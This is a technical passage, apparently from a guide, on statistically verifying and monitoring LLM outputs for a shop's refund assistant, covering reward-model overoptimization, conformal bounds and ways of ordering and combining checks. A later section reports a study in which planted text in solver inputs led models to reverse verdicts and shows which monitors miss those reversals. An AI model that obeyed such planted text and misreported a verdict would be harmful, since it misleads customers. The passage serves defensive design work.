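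The more candidates a system samples, the more likely it is to choose one that the scorer overrates. Suppose the shop's reward model gives good replies 0.9 but gives 0.99 to a reply that apologizes in every sentence. The generator writes such a reply once in 200 attempts. A customer will probably not see one if the system makes a single attempt, but with 1,000 attempts there is a 99% chance that at least one candidate apologizes this way, and the system will choose it.

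Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its preferences. They then selected outputs by the proxy's score and recorded the larger model's score, called the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, following the formula

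gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The quantity d measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the generator normally writes. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 candidates, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and drops to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

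Random noise alone doesn't explain why the gold score falls. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, a reply that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. A higher score still means a better reply on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must differ from this kind of noise, for example by being larger among unusual outputs.

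More training data for the proxy allows heavier selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much. If the proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of outputs, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where K limits how far selection may move the outputs, on the same scale as d². Once K exceeds about ln M, heavier selection can't help, because the data contain too little information about which outputs are better. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

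The greatest possible improvement grows slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles ln M but raises this limit by only about 41%. The derivation assumes that output quality follows a normal distribution. Both studies used a model in place of people, so they don't measure how far that model's preferences differ from human ones.

A team that uses best-of-N should therefore keep N modest and set a minimum score, so that it can abstain when even the best candidate is poor. It should also check a sample of the selected replies, because the reward model may be less accurate on them than on ordinary replies.

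### Repair loops

AI provers and LLM-Modulo use repair loops, in which the model reads the verifier's error message before trying again. The message can raise the chance that the next attempt succeeds, but the model may keep patching an approach that can't work. The attempts are no longer independent, so the success formula applies only approximately.

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) claim a guarantee for such loops in *The 4/δ Bound*. They divide producing verified code into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and proving the result with an SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the model retries the same stage after a failure. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or eight attempts when δ = 0.5. For any δ above zero, the chance that the loop never finishes is zero.

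The mathematics is correct, and it still works if δ varies, as long as δ never falls below a fixed minimum, but real tasks may not have such a minimum. Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials in which every run finished and the averages matched the bound. These trials used random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, with no language model or verifier, and took about a tenth of a second in total. They therefore confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about whether the assumption holds for real tasks. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift during a real run and leave tests with real models to future work.

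Other evidence suggests that the chance of success per attempt has no useful minimum. Llama 3 8B almost never solved 44 of the 128 MATH problems, and none of 175 software agents fixed 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. For the CLEVER program whose proof depends on the Collatz conjecture, the chance of success is zero until someone settles the conjecture. These failures don't come from repair loops, and good feedback might rescue some of them, but it can't help with impossible tasks.

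The paper's examples of δ are also averages. For example, 0.479 is the share of theorems in a benchmark that the prover Baldur proved in a single attempt, and its chance on a particular theorem may be higher or lower. If δ is 0.9 for half of all tasks and 0.1 for the rest, its average is 0.5. Using that average gives 4/0.5, or eight attempts, but the average number of attempts across tasks is actually (4/0.9 + 4/0.1)/2, or about 22. If δ is zero for even one task in a hundred, the average number of attempts is infinite.

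A developer can still use the model to decide when to stop resampling. At δ = 0.5, 99% of the simulated runs finished within 17 attempts. If a real loop is still running after 17 attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task is harder than the developer assumed, so the system should abstain or pass the task to a person.

A resampling loop stops when the verifier accepts an output, even if the output is wrong. If the model can't solve a task and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of ending in a false accept. Feedback can raise the false accept rate on later attempts, because a model that sees which test failed may write code that handles only that test's input. A final check on hidden tests reduces this risk.

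## Putting a statistical bound on an imperfect verifier

Resampling can't raise the share of right answers above the precision ceiling, and a shop rarely knows the error rates needed to calculate that ceiling. It can instead have a person check a random sample of the replies its verifier accepted, then use the results to calculate how high the error rate among all accepted replies could plausibly be.

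### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the person checks n accepted replies and finds no errors. If the true error rate among accepted replies is p, a sample of n is free of errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is just under 1% for n = 299 and just under 0.1% for n = 2,995. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same result. "95% confidence" means that a system with an error rate at or above the bound would produce a sample with no errors at most 5% of the time.

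The same formula bounds the false accept rate if the sample consists of wrong outputs.

If the person finds one error, the bound must also allow for samples with a single error:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

Each further error adds a term. Statisticians call the result the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Errors found | Bound after 299 cases | Cases needed for "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
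| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

The shop has to fix the sample size in advance and count every error. If it discards a batch with an error and draws a new one, it gets extra chances to pass by luck. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing one batch of 299, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such batches.

### Choosing a threshold

A learned verifier returns a score, so the shop also has to decide how high a score must be for acceptance. Conformal prediction sets such a threshold from labeled examples. Suppose the shop wants to accept at least 90% of right replies:

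1. **Calibration set.** Staff collect 19 replies that they have confirmed are right.
2. **Score.** The verifier gives each one a doubt score, which is higher for replies that look worse.
3. **Threshold.** The shop sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th lowest.
4. **Statement.** The next right reply has a doubt score at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%.

The statement holds because the new reply's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and it passes if it takes one of the first 18. This requires the 20 replies to be exchangeable, meaning every order of arrival is equally likely. In general, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th lowest of n scores, where α is the tolerated failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) puts the probability of passing between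 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The statement is true however bad the scores are. If the verifier can't tell right replies from wrong ones, the threshold still passes 90% of the right ones, but it passes about 90% of the wrong ones too.

Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of loss. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, apply it to abstention by counting a loss of 1 when the system gives a wrong answer and 0 when it gives a right one or abstains. The expected loss is then the chance that the next user receives a wrong answer. To keep that chance at or below α, the shop can use the lowest threshold for which

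(wrong replies accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 covers the worst case, in which the next reply is wrong and the verifier accepts it.

Suppose staff label 999 replies and find that 150 are wrong. In this table, higher scores are better, and the last column gives the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Accept at or above | Accepted | Wrong and accepted | (Wrong + 1)/1,000 | 95% bound on errors among accepted replies |
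|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 8 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 18 | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.7 | 750 | 38 | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| 0.6 | 900 | 72 | 7.3% | 9.6% |

With a target of 5%, conformal risk control selects 0.7 from these four thresholds. At most 5% of customers should then receive a wrong reply. That percentage includes customers who receive no reply, so the error rate among the replies sent can be higher. For example, a system that answered one question in 20 and was wrong every time would also meet the target.

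To bound the error rate among the replies it sends, the shop has to use the last column, which gives a threshold of 0.8. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which controls this rate with upper confidence bounds like those in the table, and LEC, which controls it in expectation and can set less conservative thresholds.

Testing several thresholds on the same replies raises the same problem as drawing several batches, because a threshold may pass by luck. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids this by testing thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can end on a threshold that is too lenient only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold it reaches, which happens at most 5% of the time. The shop must also use replies that were not used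 to train the verifier.

### The cost in abstentions

At a threshold of 0.8, the shop withholds about 40% of its replies. Some abstention is unavoidable. Let μ be the model's error rate over all questions, and suppose the system must keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below α. Even if every withheld answer were wrong, the system would have to withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its answers. With μ = 15% and α = 5%, that is 10.5%. The shop withholds far more because its verifier also gives low scores to many right replies.

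Kotte calculated this minimum for a target of 10%, using error rates averaged over five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

| Task | Error rate | Minimum abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from web searches (NQ Open) | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| University-level science (MMLU-STEM) | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Extracting data as JSON | 3.3% | 0% |

Kotte found a threshold that met strict targets in only 51 to 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset and score, depending on the statistical bound. Current frontier models make fewer errors and so have lower minimums. The formula is still useful for checking whether a target is realistic before building a verifier, because it needs only an estimate of the error rate.

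### Bounds on generated text

Because a question can have many acceptable answers, the system in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach et al.) returns a set of candidates. Its rules for sampling and filtering are calibrated so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes guarantees about an output set from those about individually accepted answers. A set of ten replies with only one good reply meets the guarantee for a set, but the shop would still have to find that reply before writing to the customer.

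Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, removes doubtful claims from a single answer. A model splits the answer into separate claims, and a verifier scores each one. Suppose a calibration answer describes a kettle:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It holds 1.7 liters | 0.95 | Yes |
| It switches off when the water boils | 0.85 | Yes |
| It has a five-year warranty | 0.60 | No |
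| The lid comes off | 0.40 | Yes |

The system keeps only claims that score above a threshold. For this answer, the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim is 0.60. The shop finds this threshold for each of 19 calibration answers and takes the 18th lowest, say 0.80. By the same ranking argument, there is at least a 90% chance that every claim kept in the next answer is true. If the kettle answer came next, the system would remove the false claim about the warranty, but also the true one about the lid.

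An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Suppose 60% of answers are empty, 30% contain only true claims and 10% contain a false one. The system meets its 90% target, but a quarter of its non-empty answers contain a false claim.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on biographies, math problems and search questions, giving the models reference material for each. At high factuality targets, the filter removed most of the true claims and often left answers empty or useless. They recommend also reporting what share of answers aren't empty, what share of those are fully correct, and whether a filtered answer still contains enough to answer the question.

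Better scores reduce the loss and don't require a larger model. Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or outperformed language models prompted for a score, with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) identifies the other main factor as the number of false claims the generator writes.

After filtering, a model usually has to join the remaining claims into readable text, and it can add a false claim. The guarantee covers the list of claims but not the new text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids this rewriting step by calibrating how the model samples whole answers instead of deleting parts of finished ones.

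### When the promise fails

All of these guarantees depend on live cases resembling the calibration cases. Chen and colleagues tested this by calibrating the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to answers from smaller open models. Factuality fell below the target in several tests, most clearly on math problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. Adding too few left factuality below the target.

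Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 pairings where the model's error rate exceeded the target. The fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 pairings. An adaptive method, which adjusts the threshold after each answer, also missed it in 14. This is weak evidence against adaptive methods, because the update rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after an error, which lets more answers through. A monitor that was told whether each answer was right certified none of the 16 pairings, but still let most answers through where the target was achievable. In deployment, someone would have to check every answer to provide that feedback.

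The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average across all questions. Like a well-calibrated score, it can hold overall and still fail for one kind of question, such as warranty questions. A conditional guarantee would hold within each group. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes work by Cherian and colleagues that extends conformal factuality to groups of prompts, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the prompt. The simplest fix is to calibrate each group separately, but the shop then needs enough labeled replies for each. To support "under 1%" for warranty replies alone, it needs 299 clean warranty replies.

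Basic conformal guarantees also average over calibration sets. With 19 calibration cases and a target of 90%, about one set in twelve gives a threshold that passes fewer than 80% of future correct replies. Larger sets reduce this risk. Kotte's procedure directly limits the chance of drawing a misleading set.

Wrong labels can undermine a statistical bound as much as a change in the cases can. Liu and colleagues studied systems that translate questions into database queries. A query is usually labeled correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one test database, but two queries with different meanings can return the same result on that database by chance. Liu and colleagues used these labels to calibrate abstention for a risk of 10%. When two experts judged the answers of two models, the actual risks were 20.0% and 17.2%.

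Testing each query on several databases caught more errors, but the experts still judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the accepted answers wrong. They also judged most of the rejected answers acceptable. Many of the rejections came from ambiguous questions or faulty reference queries.

Conformal factuality needs a label for every claim, and a model often supplies it. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) defines a claim as correct if a function, such as a model that judges textual support, scores it above a fixed threshold. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano and compared its labels with human ones. When a model supplies the labels, the guarantee applies to correctness as labeled by that model.

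The bound covers an average over ordinary customers, so it doesn't hold against an adversary who searches for the one wording in a thousand that the verifier wrongly accepts. It also stops applying after a model update, since the new model may make mistakes that are harder to detect. Even adding a resampling loop changes which replies reach customers, so the shop should calibrate the complete system and recalibrate it whenever any part changes.

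### Bounding what a model will do with a prompt

The methods so far bound error rates over many cases. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, instead take one prompt and bound the probability that the model's reply will pass a given check. Their program explores the tree of possible replies:

1. It picks the unfinished reply that the model is most likely to reach, beginning with the empty one.
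2. It runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. It runs the check on any reply it picks that is complete.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the replies that passed and of those that failed.

Suppose the replies that passed have a total probability of 0.70, those that failed have 0.12, and the remaining 0.18 is unexplored. The chance that a reply passes is then between 0.70 and 0.88. These limits need no confidence level because the program adds the model's probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample. If the shop requires a 90% chance of passing, it can reject the prompt without exploring the remaining replies.

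Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a passing reply was below 90%. On a test for toxic text, BEAVER showed that 279 prompts were risky for Llama 3.3 70B, while sampling replies with the same computing budget showed this for only 34. On a test for insecure code, BEAVER left 120 of the 300 prompts undecided for the same model.

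Computing the bounds for one prompt took about two minutes on one or two high-end GPUs, with replies limited to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. Longer replies can branch in more ways, so the computation grows quickly with length. The program also needs the model's token probabilities, so it mostly can't be used through a company's API. The bounds apply only to the tested weights at one sampling setting, and they depend on the check being right.

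BEAVER can't establish that a particular reply is acceptable. A business that has the check can run it on each reply before sending it, which takes much less computation than finding BEAVER's bounds. The bounds are more useful to a developer about to release a model's weights, because users can remove any check the developer adds.

To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 at random from a set of adversarial prompts and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that were risky. In a privacy test, a prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. At least 42% of the prompts were risky for each model, with 95% confidence.

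RoMA estimates robustness, meaning how often a model's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) tested it on classifiers that label a sentence as positive or negative. For each sentence, RoMA generates up to 1,000 variants by swapping words for similar ones and records the model's confidence in the runner-up label. It then tests whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and uses the distribution to estimate how often the label would change.

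RoMA needs only the model's confidence scores, not its internal weights. On six small networks, its estimates were within one percentage point of an exact method's results. RoMA took about 8 minutes per network, while the exact method took between 4 minutes and an hour. On larger networks, the exact method did not finish within 24 hours.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, which has 110 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They estimated that the models kept the correct label for 97.18% and 96.60% of variants made by swapping words. Evaluating 1,821 sentences took under 36 minutes. However, the confidence values followed a normal distribution for only 82% and 75% of the sentences. When the variants contained typing errors instead, the values weren't normal even after the transformation, so the statistical guarantee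 didn't apply. The estimate for the better model was still close, at 94.44% compared with 94.61% from an exhaustive test that took about ten hours.

*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2026), the peer-reviewed version, proposes using RoMA to monitor deployed models. A low score could be a reason to abstain, but a high score doesn't show that the answer is right. For example, a classifier that labels every sentence positive is perfectly robust, even though it is wrong about every negative sentence. RoMA also samples changes at random, so even when the score is 99%, an attacker could still find a change among the other 1%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recommends RoMA for regulating high-risk AI and cites its agreement with the exact method, but that comparison didn't include a language model.

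## Combining checks and delivering the result

A reply about a refund may have to pass a schema check, a logic solver, a learned tone score and, if it triggers a payment, a payment monitor. The shop has to decide what order to run these checks in and what to do when one returns no result. It also has to report the result to the customer without changing it, and a certificate doesn't protect that step.

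### Which check to run first

If a reply must pass every check, the order doesn't affect which replies pass. It does affect the cost, because the system can stop at the first rejection. Suppose check A costs a and rejects a share r of replies, while check B costs b and rejects a share s. Running A first costs a + (1 − r)b per reply on average, and running B first costs b + (1 − s)a. A should therefore go first when

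a/r < b/s.

Suppose an order lookup takes 0.01 seconds and rejects 20% of drafts, while a tone model takes 3 seconds and rejects 10%. The checks take 2.41 seconds on average with the lookup first and 3.01 seconds with the tone model first. A slower check should sometimes go first, as when a 2-second check rejects 40% of drafts and a 1-second check rejects 5%.

Two checks have a fixed place in the order, however much time or compute they take. The payment monitor has to run immediately before the payment, because the facts can change after an earlier check. The tone model has to run on the final text.

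Ordinary code is usually far cheaper to run than a language model. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checkers, reports that rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per citation and language models about a hundred times as much. Letting the model make several lookups multiplied the cost by another two to five without a proportional gain. The study recommends language models mainly where many citations are fake or a person reviews the flagged ones, because otherwise too many flags are false alarms.

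According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list, word filters are free and Automated Reasoning checks against one policy cost $0.17 per 1,000 text units. A text unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so a 200-character question and a 1,500-character reply make three units. Checking 1,000 such exchanges costs $0.51.

The delay is a bigger problem because each of these checks takes 5 to 15 seconds. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* suggests having the model rewrite a rejected reply and checking it again, with a limit of two to five rounds. Five checks would take 25 to 75 seconds, plus the time to write the replies.

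A slow judge can check only a sample of answers. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a language model used as a judge took 3.16 seconds per call, about 10,000 times as long as comparing an answer with a known answer. Judging a tenth of 2,000 answers would cut the judge's time from about 1.75 hours to 10.5 minutes. But when the paper's system received feedback on only a tenth of its answers, it needed ten times as many questions before it could certify its error rate, and it answered 47% of questions instead of 93%.

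Checks use more tokens in agents because planning and verification messages stay in the context, and the model processes them again on every later call. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that adding a verifier multiplied the number of model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 but the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8.

### When a check gives no answer

A system fails closed if it withholds an output when a check breaks down or is inconclusive, and fails open if it sends the output anyway. The shop should fail closed on refunds, because a wrong promise costs money. If only the tone model is down, sending an otherwise correct reply probably does less harm than sending none.

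Checks also have to fail closed when data is missing. Under the Cedar policy, a second refund went through because the `refunded` field was absent. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that treats missing data as an error and allows an action only if every relevant rule runs without error.

Failing closed blocks more legitimate work when that work often needs evidence the system lacks. In one test by Sankar and colleagues, agents could read records but had no approvals for changing them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

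"Unknown" can have several causes, which need different responses:

| Result | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The promise is neither proved nor refuted | Ask the customer for the missing fact |
| Translations of the message disagree | Ask which meaning the customer intended |
| The facts contradict each other or the policy | Check the order record, then pass the case to staff |
| The solver doesn't support the formula | Repair the formula and run the check again |
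| The solver runs out of time | Split the question into parts or pass it to staff |
| The check didn't run | Withhold the reply and alert an engineer |

*SWE-Proof* (2026) gives an example of an unsupported formula. A model writing a specification put an equality outside a postcondition instead of inside it. After 9.1 seconds, the verifier reported that it couldn't translate the line, so the result didn't show whether the program was correct. Moving the equality inside the postcondition would let the check run, but the specification would still wrongly treat two different errors as one.

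A check that never ran is easy to miss. If a developer sends Bedrock a request without marking the text to be checked, the service skips the Automated Reasoning check and the request still succeeds. The only sign is a usage counter that reads zero, so AWS tells developers to confirm that it is above zero.

Some of AWS's other suggestions would make the refund assistant fail open. When the service can't translate any part of a reply, AWS treats the reply as off-topic and suggests sending it unchecked. But the service can also fail to translate a relevant claim because the policy has no variable for it, so an unchecked promise could reach the customer. AWS's sample code also ranks "no translations" as a better result than "valid", so if one claim is proved and another isn't translated, the code reports the whole reply as valid. The shop should withhold any reply that contains an untranslated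 promise.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose the translation is wrong in at most 2% of accepted cases and the narration in at most 1%, with a sound solver between them. The final answer can be wrong only if at least one of these steps fails. If T is a translation failure and N a narration failure, then

P(T or N) = P(T) + P(N) − P(T and N) ≤ 2% + 1% = 3%.

At least 97% of accepted answers are therefore correct. This calculation, known as the union bound, doesn't assume that the failures are independent. Assuming independence would barely improve the result, since the chance of at least one failure would be 2.98% instead of at most 3%.

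The actual error rate may be much lower than 3%, because a wrong translation can still produce the right verdict. For example, the formula with d < 30 gives a wrong answer only for an unopened, working item on day 30.

Both rates must apply to accepted cases. If 2% of all translations are wrong but the system accepts only 40% of cases, all the wrong translations could be among the accepted ones, making the translation error rate there as high as 2/40, or 5%. If each rate is a 95% upper confidence bound, the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong can be as high as 10%.

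### When two checks miss the same mistakes

Translation and narration must both work, but when two checks are run on the same reply, a wrong reply gets through only if both miss it.

Suppose checks A and B each have a false accept rate of 10%. Of 1,000 wrong replies, A passes 100. If the checks' errors are independent, B also passes 10 of those 100, so the combined false accept rate is 1%.

If the checks miss different replies, none pass both and the combined rate is 0%. If they miss the same 100, the second check catches nothing the first missed and the rate is 10%. If the shop doesn't know how the errors overlap, it can claim only that the combined rate is between 0% and 10%. For false accept rates f and g, the combined rate is between max(0, f + g − 1) and min(f, g).

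Two language models that read the same ambiguous sentence may well make the same mistake, as judges often do. A language model and a database lookup are less likely to fail together, but the shop should still measure how often they do. Its normal records aren't enough, because the system stops at the first rejection and B never runs on replies that A rejected. The shop should run both checks on a random sample of replies, whatever the results, and have a person find the wrong ones. If B passes 60 of the 100 wrong replies that A missed, the combined miss rate is 6%.

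A second check also rejects more good replies. If each check rejects 5% of right replies, together they reject between 5% and 10%.

### A correct verdict, reported wrongly

In June 2026, Huang and Deng published a study of how often models misreport a solver's verdict. They divided the work into three steps: a model formalizes the question, a solver decides the formula, and a model narrates the verdict, turning it into an answer for the user. To study only narration, they kept the first two steps fixed and correct. Z3 decided formulas with 8 or 10 variables, and a separate program confirmed each verdict by checking the satisfying assignment or trying every possible assignment.

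Each question was whether a property held. The model received the formula and the confirmed verdict, explained the result, and ended with two lines restating the verdict and giving the conclusion. An attacker could add text to the formula or to a note beside the result, but couldn't change the verdict or the model's instructions. In some attacks the added text was an overt instruction, and in others it was a subtler false claim.

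Without an attack, four of the five models always reported the right conclusion, and Llama reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. The table shows how often attacks reversed the conclusion. The hardened prompt included a warning that the formula and notes were untrusted and that nothing in them could override the verdict.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 91% | 26% |
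| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28% | 1% |
| All five | 61% | 14% |

The subtler attacks worked about as often as the explicit instructions, so a filter that looks only for commands would miss many attacks. When the attacker wrote text to counter the hardened prompt, one kind of attack succeeded 43% of the time and another 22%.

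The 1% narration error rate behind the 97% figure might hold for ordinary cases, but with a rate of 14% on attacked cases, the union bound guarantees only 84% correct answers.

#### Why a monitor can miss the reversal

Suppose the solver finds that no refund is due, and three monitors could check the reply. A verdict monitor compares the verdict restated in the reply with the solver's verdict. A consistency monitor compares the reply's conclusion with the restated verdict. A conclusion monitor compares the reply's conclusion with the one that follows from the solver's verdict.

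| Reply | Verdict monitor | Consistency monitor | Conclusion monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The check found that no refund is due, so we can't refund you." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "The check found that a refund is due, so we'll refund you." | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| "The check found that no refund is due, so we'll refund you." | Pass | Flag | Flag |

A customer might notice the contradiction in the last reply, but it is much harder to notice when the verdict is a technical term such as `unsat`.

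In the study, 57% of reversals with the ordinary prompt and 53% with the hardened one were of this last kind, so a verdict monitor would have passed them. The hardened prompt made reversals rarer, but the monitor would have missed about the same share of those that remained.

The conclusion monitor catches every reversal, but software first has to find the conclusion in the reply. That was easy in the study because the last line had a fixed format. If the reply is free prose, the monitor might need another language model to find the conclusion.

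#### Would larger models do better?

The study covers only open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Huang and Deng left out closed frontier models, partly because their outputs are harder to reproduce. Frontier models may be better at ignoring planted text, but real attackers may write better attacks than the study's short templates. The largest model tested was the most vulnerable, so the results don't support a simple prediction of vulnerability from model size.

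A model that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another. In a separate test where a user insisted that the opposite answer was right, Llama contradicted the verdict in 62% of cases and gpt-oss never did. But planted text reversed gpt-oss's conclusions more often than any other model's.

A shop that uses a frontier model therefore needs its own measurements or a design that doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

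### Letting ordinary code state the conclusion

Huang and Deng recommend taking the conclusion away from the model. Ordinary code computes it from the verdict and sends it directly. For the refund assistant, this requires only a short list of sentences:

| Solver's result | Sentence sent by the code |
|---|---|
| Refund proved | "A refund of $40 is due on order 1182." |
| Refund refuted | "No refund is due on order 1182." |
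| The answer depends on a defect | "Is the item defective?" |
| Anything else | "A member of staff will reply." |

Planted text can't change these sentences because the code that writes them never reads it. Writing them in code also takes no more work than perfect monitoring. A conclusion monitor has to compute the right conclusion to check the model's, so the system may as well send the computed one.

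This reduces the rate of reversals to zero under the study's assumptions, one of which is that the formalization is faithful. If the rule contains d < 30 instead of d ≤ 30, the code will reliably send the wrong answer on day 30. With a narration error rate of zero, the earlier bound improves from 97% to 98%, and the remaining 2% comes from translation errors.

The customer reads the whole message, so the shop also has to control any text around the fixed sentence. A model that writes an introduction could still promise a refund there, and a monitor on tool calls wouldn't catch it. In customer-service and travel tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks that did their harm through the reply itself succeeded in 30.2% of cases with their monitor and 41.0% without it. The simplest solution is to send only the fixed sentence.

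Some customers will want an explanation, which is harder to reduce to a list. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained a small model to explain certificates about financial workflows. A second model reconstructs the certificate from the explanation alone, and ordinary software compares the reconstruction with the original. An explanation passes if the reconstruction contains no wrong facts.

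Of the small model's 420 explanations, 90.0% passed, compared with 76.1% for the best of 16 pairings of frontier models. The test included no attacks on either system. The small model had an advantage because, for many certificates, it generated explanations in 37 ways and used the reconstruction to choose one, while the frontier models had one attempt. But trying all 37 took only about 0.2 seconds. Most of the failed explanations assigned a fact to the wrong part of the certificate or left something out. A system built this way could send an explanation only when it passes and otherwise send the fixed sentence alone.

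This remedy doesn't apply when code can't compute the answer from a verdict, as with the question of which kettle to buy instead.

### A guarantee for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop writes its refund rule by hand, takes dates from its order database and uses fixed sentences for its replies. A language model only extracts whether the item is unopened or defective from the customer's messages. During a trial, the assistant receives 2,000 requests and decides 1,400 of them. Staff check a random sample of 400 decisions and find three wrong, which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate just under 2%. With these invented figures, the shop could write:

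| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Property of decisions | The decision sent to the customer matches the one that trained staff would reach from the policy, the order record and the customer's messages. |
| Strength | At least 98% of decisions sent have this property, with 95% confidence. |
| Property of payments | Total refunds on an order never exceed the price paid. This always holds under the assumptions below. |
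| Assumptions for decisions | New requests resemble those in the trial. Staff label the sample correctly. |
| Assumptions for payments | Every refund passes through the monitor, which reserves the amount before payment. The recorded prices are right, and the monitor, database and payment service work correctly. |
| Versions | Policy 7, formal rule 7.2, extraction prompt 14 and reply sentences 5, with the recorded releases of the language model, solver and payment monitor. |
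| Evidence | Three errors in 400 randomly selected decisions. The rule gave the approved answer in all 244 test cases. The log holds a certificate for every verdict. |
| Abstention rate | The assistant passed 600 of 2,000 requests, or 30%, to staff. |
| Not covered | Warranty claims, messages in languages other than English, false statements about the item's condition, and customers who search for wording that the model misreads. |

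At 98%, as many as 28 of the 1,400 decisions could still be wrong, and the shop has to decide whether to accept that. Tick boxes for the item's condition would reduce the number because the model would have nothing to extract.

The payment guarantee holds even against a hostile customer, because the monitor doesn't depend on how the model interprets the message. But the monitor allows refunds that aren't due, as long as they are within the limit.

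### What to log

AWS recommends logging the time, a request number, the question and reply, the translated facts and claims, the result and the rules behind it, the action taken, and the policy version. If the reply was rewritten, the log should include each version and its result.

The refund assistant should also record:

- the exact message the customer received, because the verdict alone wouldn't reveal a narration error
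- the versions of the model, prompt, solver and reply sentences
- the certificate and the formula it applies to
- which checks ran, how long they took, and which gave no answer
- every abstention, since the shop can't calculate the abstention rate from accepted cases alone

AWS suggests storing the log where nobody can alter it unnoticed. These records contain customers' messages, so the shop should also limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

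### When to validate the system again

The guarantee applies only to the listed versions. AWS saves each deployed policy as a version that nobody can edit, and developers can rerun saved tests when they make a new one. The tests that the shop needs to repeat depend on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
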